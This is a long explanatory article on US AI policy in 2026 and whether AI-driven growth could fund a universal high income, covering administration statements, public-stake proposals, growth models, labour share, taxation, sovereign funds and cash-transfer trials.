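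The White House makes larger promises on SI.gov. It argues that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap the economic and security rewards". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained almost the same sentence, with "military" in place of "security". In both versions, the rewards go to a country. The White House also promises the American people a golden age of "human flourishing" on the site, but it doesn't explain how the country's rewards would reach them.

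AI may also benefit people through scientific research. In November 2025 Trump began the Genesis Mission to apply AI to research. The White House says it joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The department wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. This part of the administration's account comes closest to Musk's, because a new drug or a cheaper battery can help people who have never worked for an AI company, although someone still has to pay for the drug.

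Trump's comparison with the Industrial Revolution is less reassuring than he probably intended. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later, and the workers' descendants became far richer than almost anyone alive in 1780, but someone who started work at a cotton mill in 1800 saw little of the gain. If AI followed the same course, Trump could be right about the size of the benefits and most workers could still wait decades for their share.

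### Data centres and the race with China

After the lunch, Trump told reporters that technology companies would make "massive contributions to communities" that accepted their data centres, according to TechSpot. He was referring to money for schools and steps on energy costs that he said the executives had agreed to.

Apart from Musk's remarks, this was the closest anyone came that day to offering people part of AI's proceeds without requiring them to have a job or own stock. But the offer was small. Trump named no sum, and a town without a data centre would get nothing. Data centres also use a great deal of electricity, which can push up local bills, so a company that promises to reduce energy costs may only be offsetting an increase it caused.

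Trump also warned that if towns kept opposing data centres, the companies would "be forced to go overseas or other locations". He said the only reason to oppose one was a wish to "end up being backwards and poor".

The warning makes more sense for the country than for any single town. If every town refused data centres, the United States would lose the investment. But a town that turns one down loses only the tax revenue and building work, because its residents can still use AI that runs in another state. Each town therefore has a reason to hope that another will accept, which helps explain why most voters in that month's polls opposed a data centre near their homes. Calling these towns backward probably won't persuade them, though larger payments might persuade some.

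Asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He also said the country "automatically" had regulation through the Justice Department and the FBI. AI companies do have to obey the criminal law like anyone else, but prosecutors usually act after the harm is done, and much of what worries people about AI, such as losing a job to it, isn't a crime.

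Trump presented AI as urgent because the United States was in a race with China that would have a winner, a loser and no "second place". The two governments had agreed the week before, during Xi's visit, to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump played down the agreement, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

If second place is worthless, anything that slows American companies is intolerable, including safety laws and towns' planning decisions. But countries that adopted electricity or computers later than the United States still gained enormously, and Americans gained from inventions made elsewhere. The fear of coming second is therefore a poor guide to how people get richer, though it may be reasonable when applied to weapons. Musk, speaking beside Trump, promised better medical care to everyone in the world, which would include more than a billion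 people in China.

### Vance's case for higher wages

Vice President JD Vance was at the lunch, but Rugaber and colleagues do not quote him. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he had argued for working with AI companies and said that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also said that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety".

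In the same speech, Vance warned that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. Sacks later accused Amodei of seeking safety rules that would serve his own company.

In the Paris speech, Vance also gave the administration's clearest explanation of how ordinary people would gain from AI. He promised a "pro-worker growth path" for AI. He expected it to make workers more productive and so raise their wages and improve their benefits.

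A nurse who can use AI to care for six patients in the time she used to need for four is worth more to a hospital, so her pay should rise if hospitals compete for nurses. But if the AI does her whole job, the hospital has no reason to pay her.

Vance thinks new technology usually helps workers. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that cash machines had changed what bank tellers did but had not wiped out their jobs, as people once feared they would. Musk made a similar argument at the White House, using the example of human computers.

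### An AI chief, five days later

Trump had no AI chief on the day of the lunch. David Sacks had held the post as a special government employee, a part-time status meant for people who work no more than 130 days a year. By early June he had left, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was about to leave too, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

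Trump had been talking about a new "AI czar" and an "AI Force" for more than a week. *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (Gold, 2026) reported that morning that neither had taken concrete form. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been a frontrunner until Trump ruled him out, saying he didn't want the job. Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, had also been mentioned. Later that day Trump said he was "very close" to announcing somebody, according to a Deadline report cited in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

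Trump kept his word on Sunday 4 October, when he gave the post and the Super Intelligence Force to Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes Trump's list of the groups that the task force would deal with: consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list does not include trade unions or employers outside the AI industry, and those employers will decide most of what happens to wages.

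Sacks, who came to the lunch as an investor, continued to advise Trump without the title. Critics had long objected to his being both an adviser and an investor. In July, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group on the left, accused him of steering policy to benefit an industry in which he had extensive investments. The White House had given him ethics waivers while he was in office, and he denied any conflict of interest.

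### How the gains would reach people

The administration relies on five main means of spreading the gains from AI:

| Means | What the administration offers | Who gains first |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Light regulation and support for exports | Owners of AI companies, and people they hire |
| Construction | Faster federal permits for data centres | Builders, electricians and their suppliers |
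| Energy | Company money to hold down local costs | Households near data centres |
| Productivity | AI that helps people do more in an hour | Workers whose employers raise their pay |
| Training | AI lessons in schools, retraining and apprenticeships | Pupils, and adults who find work afterwards |

Suppose a 60-year-old bookkeeper in Ohio loses her job to rising productivity because her firm now does its accounts with AI. If her retirement savings are in shares, she gains something from the investment boom. She is unlikely to become an electrician. Her electricity bill might fall, but only if she lives near certain data centres.

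The training initiatives on SI.gov are mostly for schoolchildren and their teachers, but the administration has made some plans for adults. In April 2025 Trump set a goal of more than a million new apprentices a year. The Action Plan promised that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work — not replacing it", and then recommended that the Labor Department pay for rapid retraining for people who lost their jobs to AI. The recommendation is more useful to the bookkeeper than the promise, though it assumes that AI will replace some workers, which the promise seemed to rule out. Retraining could get her another job if an employer is willing to hire a beginner in her sixties and AI doesn't replace her there too.

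Most of these means therefore depend on employment. This is sensible when nearly everybody who wants a job can find one, and unemployment was still low in September 2026. In the jobless future that Musk used to describe, shareholders would still do well, but productivity would stop raising most people's wages, retraining would not lead to jobs, and robots would presumably do the construction.

### Officials on a universal income

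No official seems to have endorsed a universal income on 29 September or in the nearly ten weeks since. The clearest statement on the subject came in June 2025, when Sacks, then AI czar, wrote on X that the left imagined an economy in which people stopped working and lived on government benefits. "This is their fantasy; it's not going to happen," he wrote. Two months later he called predictions of mass job losses overhyped.

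Sacks was attacking the left, but Musk had been predicting a world without work for at least a year and a half by then. Until a few days earlier, Musk had also been the most famous member of the administration.

Other economic officials have mostly avoided the question of payments by predicting that jobs will last. Bessent answered Musk in 2025 by saying there would always be work. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went further in April of that year, telling CNBC that Americans would look after the machines in highly automated factories and that their children and grandchildren would work in the same kind of plant. Musk, by contrast, expects work to be optional for those grandchildren.

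Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, was more candid about the downsides. In November 2025 he told CNBC that there might be a "quiet time in the labor market", because AI was making workers so productive that firms didn't necessarily need to hire new graduates. The mechanism Vance described also affects people who don't yet have a job, because a firm whose existing workers become more valuable needs fewer of them.

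The Council of Economic Advisers, the president's economists, considered inequality in a January 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The title refers to the gap that opened between industrial countries and the rest during the nineteenth century. The paper is mainly about the danger that AI could open a similar gap between countries today, in which American workers and shareholders would be on the same side.

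### Trump's idea of a public stake

Trump has come closer to proposing a universal payment than any of his officials. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters on Air Force One that the government might take shares in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

His idea was to make the American public "partners" in the companies. According to Wallstreetcn's *美国版“AI全民红利”？* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg's, he was open to putting the shares into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, and sharing out the returns. "It would make 'em rich," he said (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026).

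The proposal seems to have come from the industry. Wallstreetcn reports that Altman suggested government shareholdings to the administration in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a "public wealth fund", and in one version under discussion, several AI companies would donate the shares. Anthropic did not take part. By July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

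OpenAI was worth about $850 billion at the time, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). A 5% stake would have been worth $42.5 billion, or roughly $125 for each person in the United States. The government could sell the shares and pay that out once. It could also keep them and pay out the dividends, but OpenAI was losing money and had no profits to distribute.

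Other companies could add to the fund, and its shares might become far more valuable. They should if AI produces anything like the abundance Musk expects. The best argument for the fund is that, if it starts early, it would own shares before the boom and so could spread the gains as intended. The bookkeeper would also qualify, without having to find another job first. But $125 would not make anyone rich, and Trump has not proposed anything large enough to count as a universal basic income, let alone a universal high income.

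The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, so Trump has no objection in principle to public ownership. Stan points out that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in AI companies. The idea does not appear to have moved beyond talks, and the accord the executives signed in September does not include it.

Sacks opposed this too. He warned that nationalising AI would speed up the merger of government and corporations, and that the United States could end up with a system of surveillance and social credit, in which the state scores citizens on their behaviour. His fear is reasonable if the government controls a company, but it applies much less to a 5% stake, particularly one without voting rights. Sacks rejected both government payments and public shareholdings, which leaves wages and private investment as the ways for people to benefit.

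### Where Trump and Musk agree

Trump and Musk both prioritise growth. They expect AI to make the country much richer and want many more data centres, some of which Musk's companies own. Neither has explained in any detail how to divide the proceeds.

Musk and Trump agree less on regulation than they appeared to outside the West Wing. Musk signed a voluntary accord and raised no public objection to Trump's praise of self-policing. But in 2024 he backed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks, and in September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's slowdown. He seems to accept rules against disaster more readily than Trump does. He has asked for hardly any economic rules, which is odd given that he expects money to lose its meaning.

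The administration and Musk disagree mainly about what income will depend on. The administration predicts that people will have better jobs, while Musk usually predicts that they won't need jobs. Both predictions could come true, one after the other, if wages rise for a long time before robots take over most work. The administration would then be right for perhaps a generation but have nothing prepared for the next one.

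### Criticism from left and right

Most of the criticism in Congress that day was about safety. While the executives were at the White House, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked a Democratic bill on AI in the Senate. Mark Warner had asked to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can prevent by objecting.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers of frontier models would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

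Warner said he put safety before jobs because if Congress got safety wrong, it might never get to the other problems, including the workforce. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies on their way to "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. He was talking about safety, but the same question applies to abundance, because a company that owes its shareholders the highest possible profit has no obvious reason to share that profit with everyone else.

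Cruz replied that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He said federal standards also had to address the patchwork of state laws, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Speaker Mike Johnson promised only that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel".

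Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in the week of Trump's remarks on Air Force One that would make leading AI companies hand over 50% of their shares to a sovereign wealth fund, which would pay the public. He argues that AI was built on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it creates should benefit everyone. At OpenAI's valuation at the time, half the company was worth about $1,250 per person. Republicans were sceptical, and the bill was unlikely to pass.

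A 50% stake, unlike a 5% stake, could give the government control of a company. It would also take a large part of investors' expected return, so they might put less money into AI. Sanders may not mind that, since he wants to slow AI down.

The populist right shares some of these worries. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote in The Washington Post on the day of the lunch that frontier models should, for national security reasons, undergo mandatory testing before deployment. In November 2025, he and Warner also introduced a bill to make large companies report to the Labor Department the jobs they cut because of AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, warned in May 2025 that AI would eviscerate entry-level office jobs for people under 30. Hassett made a similar prediction on CNBC six months later.

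Vance tried to answer the populists in a March 2025 speech to technology investors, in which he called himself "a proud member of both tribes". He argued that cheap labour from immigration and factories abroad had made American companies lazy about innovation. Restricting it, he said, would lead them to invest in machines that made American workers more productive and better paid. This might help a welder whose employer buys better equipment, but it does less for the graduates Bannon had in mind, because AI is the cheap labour competing with them.

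The executives did not assume the White House's approach would last. Three days after the lunch, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were bracing for a Congress under Democratic control.

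## Could everyone have a high income?

For everyone to have a high income, the economy would have to produce far more than it does now, and that output would have to be shared widely. How hard each step is depends on the country. American GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year, is roughly $32 trillion. Divided equally among about 270 million adults, that would be $118,500 each, nearly twice what a typical full-time worker earns. Nobody could hand out all of GDP, but sharing seems to be at least as big an obstacle in the United States as output. The world produces only about $36,000 per adult, even after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries.

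### Growth so far

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth a whole year would bring if the quarter's pace lasted, which it rarely does. Growth had slowed to 0.2% at the end of 2025, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), and was 2.5% and 2.2% in the next two quarters, according to the Bureau's *GDP Price Index* (2026) page. Over those four quarters, the economy grew by about 2.3%, almost the same as the 2.2% the Bureau first estimated for 2025.

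Forecasters also expected the pace to drop. On the day of the announcement, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reported a running estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter.

AI contributed to the third-quarter figure mainly because companies were spending money on it. Brown links the strong investment to the construction of AI infrastructure. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside later proves useful.

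Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better test of whether AI is already making more goods and services possible. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but in manufacturing, where most robots work, it rose by only 0.3%. Over the whole year it rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the American average since 1947.

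Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks that even the recent gains began before AI could have caused them (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). If Daco is right, any boost from AI would be still to come, which is good for Musk's case, but the growth figures contain little evidence for his forecast yet.

### What robots can do

Musk expects robots to provide most of the abundance. According to Hilotin, this would require much more capable AI, humanoid robots cheap and reliable enough for mass use, far more automated manufacturing, and plenty of energy and computing power.

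The AI part has advanced fastest, and it is now making robots more capable. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a set of models for controlling robots. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Humanoids could hardly do useful factory work like this a few years ago.

Factories need a success rate above 96%, though. A robot that handled 500 parts in a shift and failed with 4% of them would make 20 mistakes, and somebody would have to notice and correct each one. If a job had ten steps and the robot got each one right 96% of the time, it would finish without a mistake only about two times in three.

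General-purpose language models can now control robots too. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had several models attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. If general models keep improving at this, robot makers won't have to train a new system for each job.

In January 2026 Musk told investors that Tesla's Optimus robot was still in research and development and was not yet doing significant work in Tesla's factories. He also said Tesla would stop making two of its older car models and use the space in its California factory for a line that could eventually build a million robots a year.

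The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work worldwide in 2024, most of them mechanical arms bolted to a floor. Adding a million humanoids a year would be a large increase. But the United States has more than 160 million workers, so at that rate Tesla would need more than 160 years to build one robot for each of them. Musk's forecast depends on production continuing to multiply, which is most likely if robots can build robots.

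### If machines could do all the work

In standard economic models, output comes from labour and from capital, such as machines and buildings. A bakery with five bakers gains a lot from its second oven and almost nothing from its twentieth, because nobody is free to use it. Investment therefore brings smaller and smaller gains unless the number of workers also rises or technology improves.

That limit disappears if machines can do everything the bakers do. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, makes goods worth $50,000 a year and lasts ten years, and its owner spends half of what it makes on more robots. An owner with 100 robots can then buy 25 new ones in a year while ten wear out, so the fleet grows by 15% a year and doubles in about five years. If the price of a robot falls to $50,000, the owner can buy 50 instead, and the fleet doubles in about two years.

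These figures are invented, but they show that the growth rate depends on how quickly a robot earns back its cost and how much of its output the owner reinvests. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses "explosive" for growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. AI could also speed up growth by doing research that improves the robots.

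The result changes a great deal if even a few essential tasks still need people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that the tasks hardest to improve can hold back the whole economy. For example, if design and paperwork were a fifth of the work of building a house and AI did them instantly, the other four-fifths would still take as long as before. Builders could then put up at most 25% more houses.

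In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over by the likely savings on each. This method is sensible for a technology that does a fixed set of tasks, but he based the set on what AI could do in about 2023, and it has grown enormously since. Repeating the calculation with the AI of late 2026 would surely give a larger number, though not necessarily a huge one.

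### Institutions and the pace of change

Even if the machines existed, people would have to reorganise their work around them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and take seriously the prospect of AI that improves itself. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of this transformation more than the technology's abilities will. They call the opposing view "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will simply overcome these obstacles.

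Two of the three had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Electricity illustrates the delay they have in mind. Factory owners who bought electric motors in the 1890s often replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same belts and shafts. The big gains came decades later, after engineers gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the buildings to suit the flow of work.

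Rebuilding a hospital or a tax office would take at least as long as rebuilding a cotton mill. Laws require a licensed person to approve many decisions, and somebody has to be liable when things go wrong. Physical growth also needs permission, and most Americans already oppose a data centre near their homes.

People who expect explosive growth can reasonably reply that old institutions need not change if new ones can replace them. Musk predicts that companies built around AI will drive the others out of business. Unlike the electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, AI could also do much of the reorganising. Early growth could come from a fairly small part of the economy, in which robots build robots, power plants and chip factories, while hospitals carry on much as before. If one country refused to allow this, another might accept it for fear of falling behind.

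Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed such arguments in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) and concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be confident of it. The disagreement is about whether that self-expanding sector could grow without much cooperation from everyone else. It would need land, minerals, electricity and permits, so governments and voters would have many chances to slow it down.

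The evidence so far is closer to what Kapoor and colleagues expect. AI systems improved very quickly in 2026, but the American economy grew at its usual rate. This evidence isn't decisive, because the models of explosive growth also predict fairly ordinary rates until machines can do nearly all the work.

### The share that goes to workers

Most people get their share of the economy's output as wages, and the share paid as wages is shrinking. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Gross domestic income is the total earned from production and should in principle equal GDP, the measure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). The year was on track to be the only one since 1929 in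 which workers received less than half of gross domestic income.

Another official measure of the labour share is higher but has also fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. According to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), this share was 63.9% at the start of 2000 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. Profits rose by 9% between the first and second quarters.

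Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. Reuters' *US workers’ share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) describes a productivity boom in which output was growing faster than wages, so workers received a smaller share of a larger total. In the third quarter, output per hour rose at a rate of 3.6% while the labour cost of each unit of output fell by 0.7%, which implies that hourly pay rose by about 2.9%. Consumer prices rose by 2.1%, so real hourly pay was growing at roughly 0.8% a year, less than a quarter as fast as output per hour.

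AI can't have caused most of this decline, which began more than 20 years before ChatGPT. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, dominant companies and older kinds of automation, without agreeing on how much each matters. The United States let the decline happen, which matters more for Musk's forecast than what caused it. Each percentage point of a $32 trillion economy is worth about $1,200 a year per adult, and the public hasn't received the lost share in another form.

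Full automation would push labour's share of income down much further. *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, considers an economy in which computers can do all the essential work. In that economy, nobody would pay a person more than it costs to run the computers that could replace them. Wages need not collapse, but labour's share would fall towards zero as the number of computers grows.

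Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described two possible futures in November. If AI companies keep competing, AI might become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", with gains spread widely as they were with the internet. If a handful of companies win, the gains could go mainly to their owners. Barr did not predict either future and said nobody knew how widely the benefits would spread.

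Apart from wages, the gains can reach people in three main ways: lower prices, government cash payments funded by taxes, and ownership of the machines.

### Falling prices

If robots make a chair for a tenth of the old cost and their owners compete for customers, the price of chairs should fall to about a tenth too. The same happened with lighting, clothes, televisions and computing, which is why a person on an ordinary wage today can own things that no king had in 1800. Central banks usually aim for a little inflation, so incomes would probably rise faster than prices, rather than prices falling overall.

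Competition is essential for passing lower costs on to customers. A company with a patent or the only good robot can cut its costs by 90%, lower its price by 10% and keep the rest of the savings as profit, which is the danger in Barr's second scenario.

Some things also stay scarce however good the machines are. Robots could build a flat cheaply, but they can't create more land in the middle of San Francisco. American households spend about a third of their budgets on housing. If the price of everything else fell by 90% and housing costs didn't change, a household that now spends $78,000 a year would need about $31,000. Its costs would fall by 60%, which would still be a big improvement.

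Even this is too optimistic for popular places. If people save money on food and furniture, they and their neighbours can all offer more for the same houses. That would bid up prices, and some of the gain from robots would go to landowners. The same applies to seats at a cup final or places at a famous university, since not everyone can have something that people want because it is exclusive.

In any version of this route, people with no income would still need some money. Falling prices could let a modest payment buy a lot, but someone would have to provide it.

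### Cash from taxes

If a high income means $60,000 a year, which is close to the median pay of a full-time worker, providing it to each of 270 million American adults would cost $16.2 trillion a year. That is about half of a $32 trillion GDP, and slightly more than all American employers now pay in wages and benefits.

Americans currently pay about a quarter of GDP in federal, state and local taxes. Funding the payment while the government kept doing everything else would therefore take roughly three times as much tax revenue in total. Replacing Social Security pensions with the payment would save only about a tenth of the cost.

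Growth makes this much easier. If GDP doubled, and the number of adults and the value of the payment stayed the same after inflation, $16.2 trillion would be about a quarter of GDP. Some growth rates would get there much sooner than others:

| Growth per year | Comparison | Years for GDP to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | The United States in 2025 | 32 |
| 4.3% | The annual rate in the third quarter of 2026 | 16 |
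| 10% | China's average during its fastest three decades | 7 |
| 30% | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | Under 3 |

Even then, funding the payment and today's public services would require taxes of about half of GDP. That is unusual but conceivable, since Denmark, one of the most heavily taxed rich countries, collects about 45%.

The gross cost also exaggerates the burden, because most people would both pay the tax and receive the payment. Suppose that GDP had doubled and a 25% tax on all income funded the scheme. Someone who earned $100,000 would pay $25,000 and receive $60,000, while someone who earned $1 million would pay $250,000 and receive the same $60,000. Only people who earned more than $240,000 would pay more than they received. The real tax rate would have to be higher, since about a sixth of GDP replaces worn-out buildings and equipment and isn't income that anyone can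 spend.

The calculation also holds the payment at $60,000 while everyone else gets richer. That amount is half of average output per adult today and would be a quarter after the doubling. People could buy as much with it as before but might no longer think of it as a high income, particularly in a city where richer neighbours push up rents. A payment that kept up with the economy would always cost half of GDP.

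A more serious problem is what the government would tax. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. Suppose GDP doubled to $64 trillion while the workers' share fell to 20%. Total pay would drop from about $16 trillion to less than $13 trillion. The other $51 trillion would go mainly to owners, and the payment would take nearly a third of it.

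In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that governments could at first rely more on taxing what people spend, whether the money came from a wage or a dividend. But if AI systems eventually used much of the economy's output themselves, for example to build more computers, human spending would become a small part of the total and the government would have to tax the AI systems. Taxing them too heavily would slow their growth and leave less to tax later, so Korinek and Lockwood compare setting this tax to managing a forest, where cutting more trees now means less wood in future.

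A company can avoid tax by registering its patents in a country with low taxes or building its next data centre there. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that a tax strong enough to prevent extreme inequality after full automation would need international coordination, because capital would otherwise move to wherever the tax was lowest. The record of such coordination is discouraging. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main parts.

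Land is much harder to hide or move. A tax on its value would also recover some of what landowners gain when everything else gets cheaper, so it fits well with the falling-price route. Data centres and power stations are in between, because their owners can't easily move them once they are built but can put the next ones elsewhere.

Owners can also use politics. Governments today depend on people's work for most of their revenue, and workers can strike. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare oil states, whose rulers often neglect the population because they don't need its taxes, with a future in which AI supplies the revenue. Norway has oil and treats its citizens very well, but it was a stable democracy before it found any. If that comparison holds, voters would do better to secure their claim to a share of the income while employers still need them.

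### Owning the machines

If everyone owned part of the robots, the fall in the labour share would matter less, because people would receive the profits instead. But at the moment the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the company shares that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1%.

Alaska already pays every resident a small yearly dividend from a fund that has received part of the state's oil revenue since the 1970s. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025. Ioana Marinescu, the economist who doubted Musk's timeline, studied the scheme with Damon Jones. They found that it had not reduced employment overall, though more people worked part-time.

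Norway's much larger fund, the biggest of its kind in the world, holds roughly $2 trillion for only 5.6 million people, or more than $350,000 each. The government aims to spend about 3% of it a year, mostly on ordinary public services. If it paid that money out instead, each person would get around $11,000 a year, less than a fifth of the $60,000.

A fund earning 4% a year would need $405 trillion to pay every American adult $60,000 a year. American households owned about $180 trillion at the end of 2025, after subtracting debts. Robots might earn higher returns, but even at 10% the fund would need $162 trillion, which is most of what Americans own.

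Norway and Alaska also started with publicly owned oil, an advantage the United States lacks with AI. The federal government would have to tax the AI companies, buy their shares on the market, or persuade them to donate shares, as in the proposals that Trump and OpenAI discussed. Buying becomes less useful the longer the government waits, because share prices rise to include the profits that investors expect.

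People who are given a share of ownership can also lose it. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people were poor and unsure what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them for very little, and a few rich men ended up controlling the best companies. A public fund that nobody can sell avoids this, but whoever runs the government then has great influence over the companies and can be tempted to spend the capital.

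The three ways could work together. Lower prices would reduce the payment people need, a land tax could pay for part of it, and a fund could supply more as it grew. Hilotin points out that nobody has yet demonstrated a way to distribute the gains on the scale Musk has in mind. The example suggests that a shortage of money is not the main reason. If the owners of capital allowed it, a rich country with 4% growth could pay for a good standard of living within a generation.

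### Everyone in the world

Musk's promise about medical care was to everyone in the world, and his "universal" income is presumably for everyone too. The world has about 5.8 billion adults. Giving each of them what $60,000 buys in the United States would cost about $350 trillion a year, which is more than the world's total output of roughly $210 trillion, measured the same way.

World output would have to grow more than sixfold before a high income for everyone cost only a quarter of it. That would take 64 years at the recent growth rate of about 3% a year, and 20 years at 10%. For the world, then, output is a large part of the problem, and people now in middle age would see Musk's forecast come true only if growth were close to the fastest rates in the growth models.

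Sharing would also be harder, because no government can tax the owners of AI in California and send the money to Malawi without the consent of American voters. Rich countries have shown limited interest in giving on that scale. Their official aid in 2024 was about $212 billion, or 0.33% of their national income, which is about $26 for each person on earth.

Ownership doesn't cross borders much more easily. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and a public fund in either country would almost certainly pay its own citizens. Poor countries could buy shares, but they have little money to spend on them. They might also lose income if robots in rich countries made the clothes and electronics that their factories now export.

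That leaves falling prices as the most promising way for the benefits to reach poor countries. Mobile phones became useful to Kenyan farmers without any money from the company that invented them. If AI advice costs almost nothing to supply, any farmer or nurse with an internet connection can use it. Robots are heavier and more expensive, and they need electricity and spare parts, so they would probably arrive later. Lower prices could make life in poor countries much better, but they wouldn't be enough to give Malawi an American standard of living.

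### What the cash-transfer trials found

Researchers have tested regular, unconditional payments in many places. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the largest recent American trial. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 randomly chosen participants in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave the other 2,000 participants $50 a month for comparison. All were aged 21 to 40 and had low or moderate incomes. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%.

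In the first results, published in 2024, people who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. They spent more on basics such as food and rent, and on helping other people. They reported less stress and better mental health in the first year, but both improvements had faded by the second.

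The biggest trial anywhere is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly has paid more than 20,000 people. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues divided 295 villages by lot into four groups:

- 44 villages where every adult gets about 75 cents a day for 12 years
- 80 villages where every adult got the same amount for two years
- 71 villages where every adult got the two years' money at once, about $500
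- 100 villages that got nothing.

Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that the payments had not made people work less overall. Many had moved from working for others to running small businesses. This shift was larger among people who received a lump sum or were promised payments for 12 years than among those who expected the money to stop after two years, although the 12-year and two-year groups had by then received the same amount. People evidently plan differently when they can count on an income, which is a reason to be careful with the three-year American results.

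In another large Kenyan experiment, Dennis Egger and colleagues studied how payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households across 653 villages affected prices. The money was worth over 15% of the local economy at its peak, yet prices rose by only about 0.1%. Neighbours who received nothing also benefited, because the recipients spent the money in local shops. This is some evidence against the fear that a universal income would simply push up prices. But the villages had spare capacity, so shopkeepers could serve more customers without much extra cost, which a landlord in Manhattan can't do.

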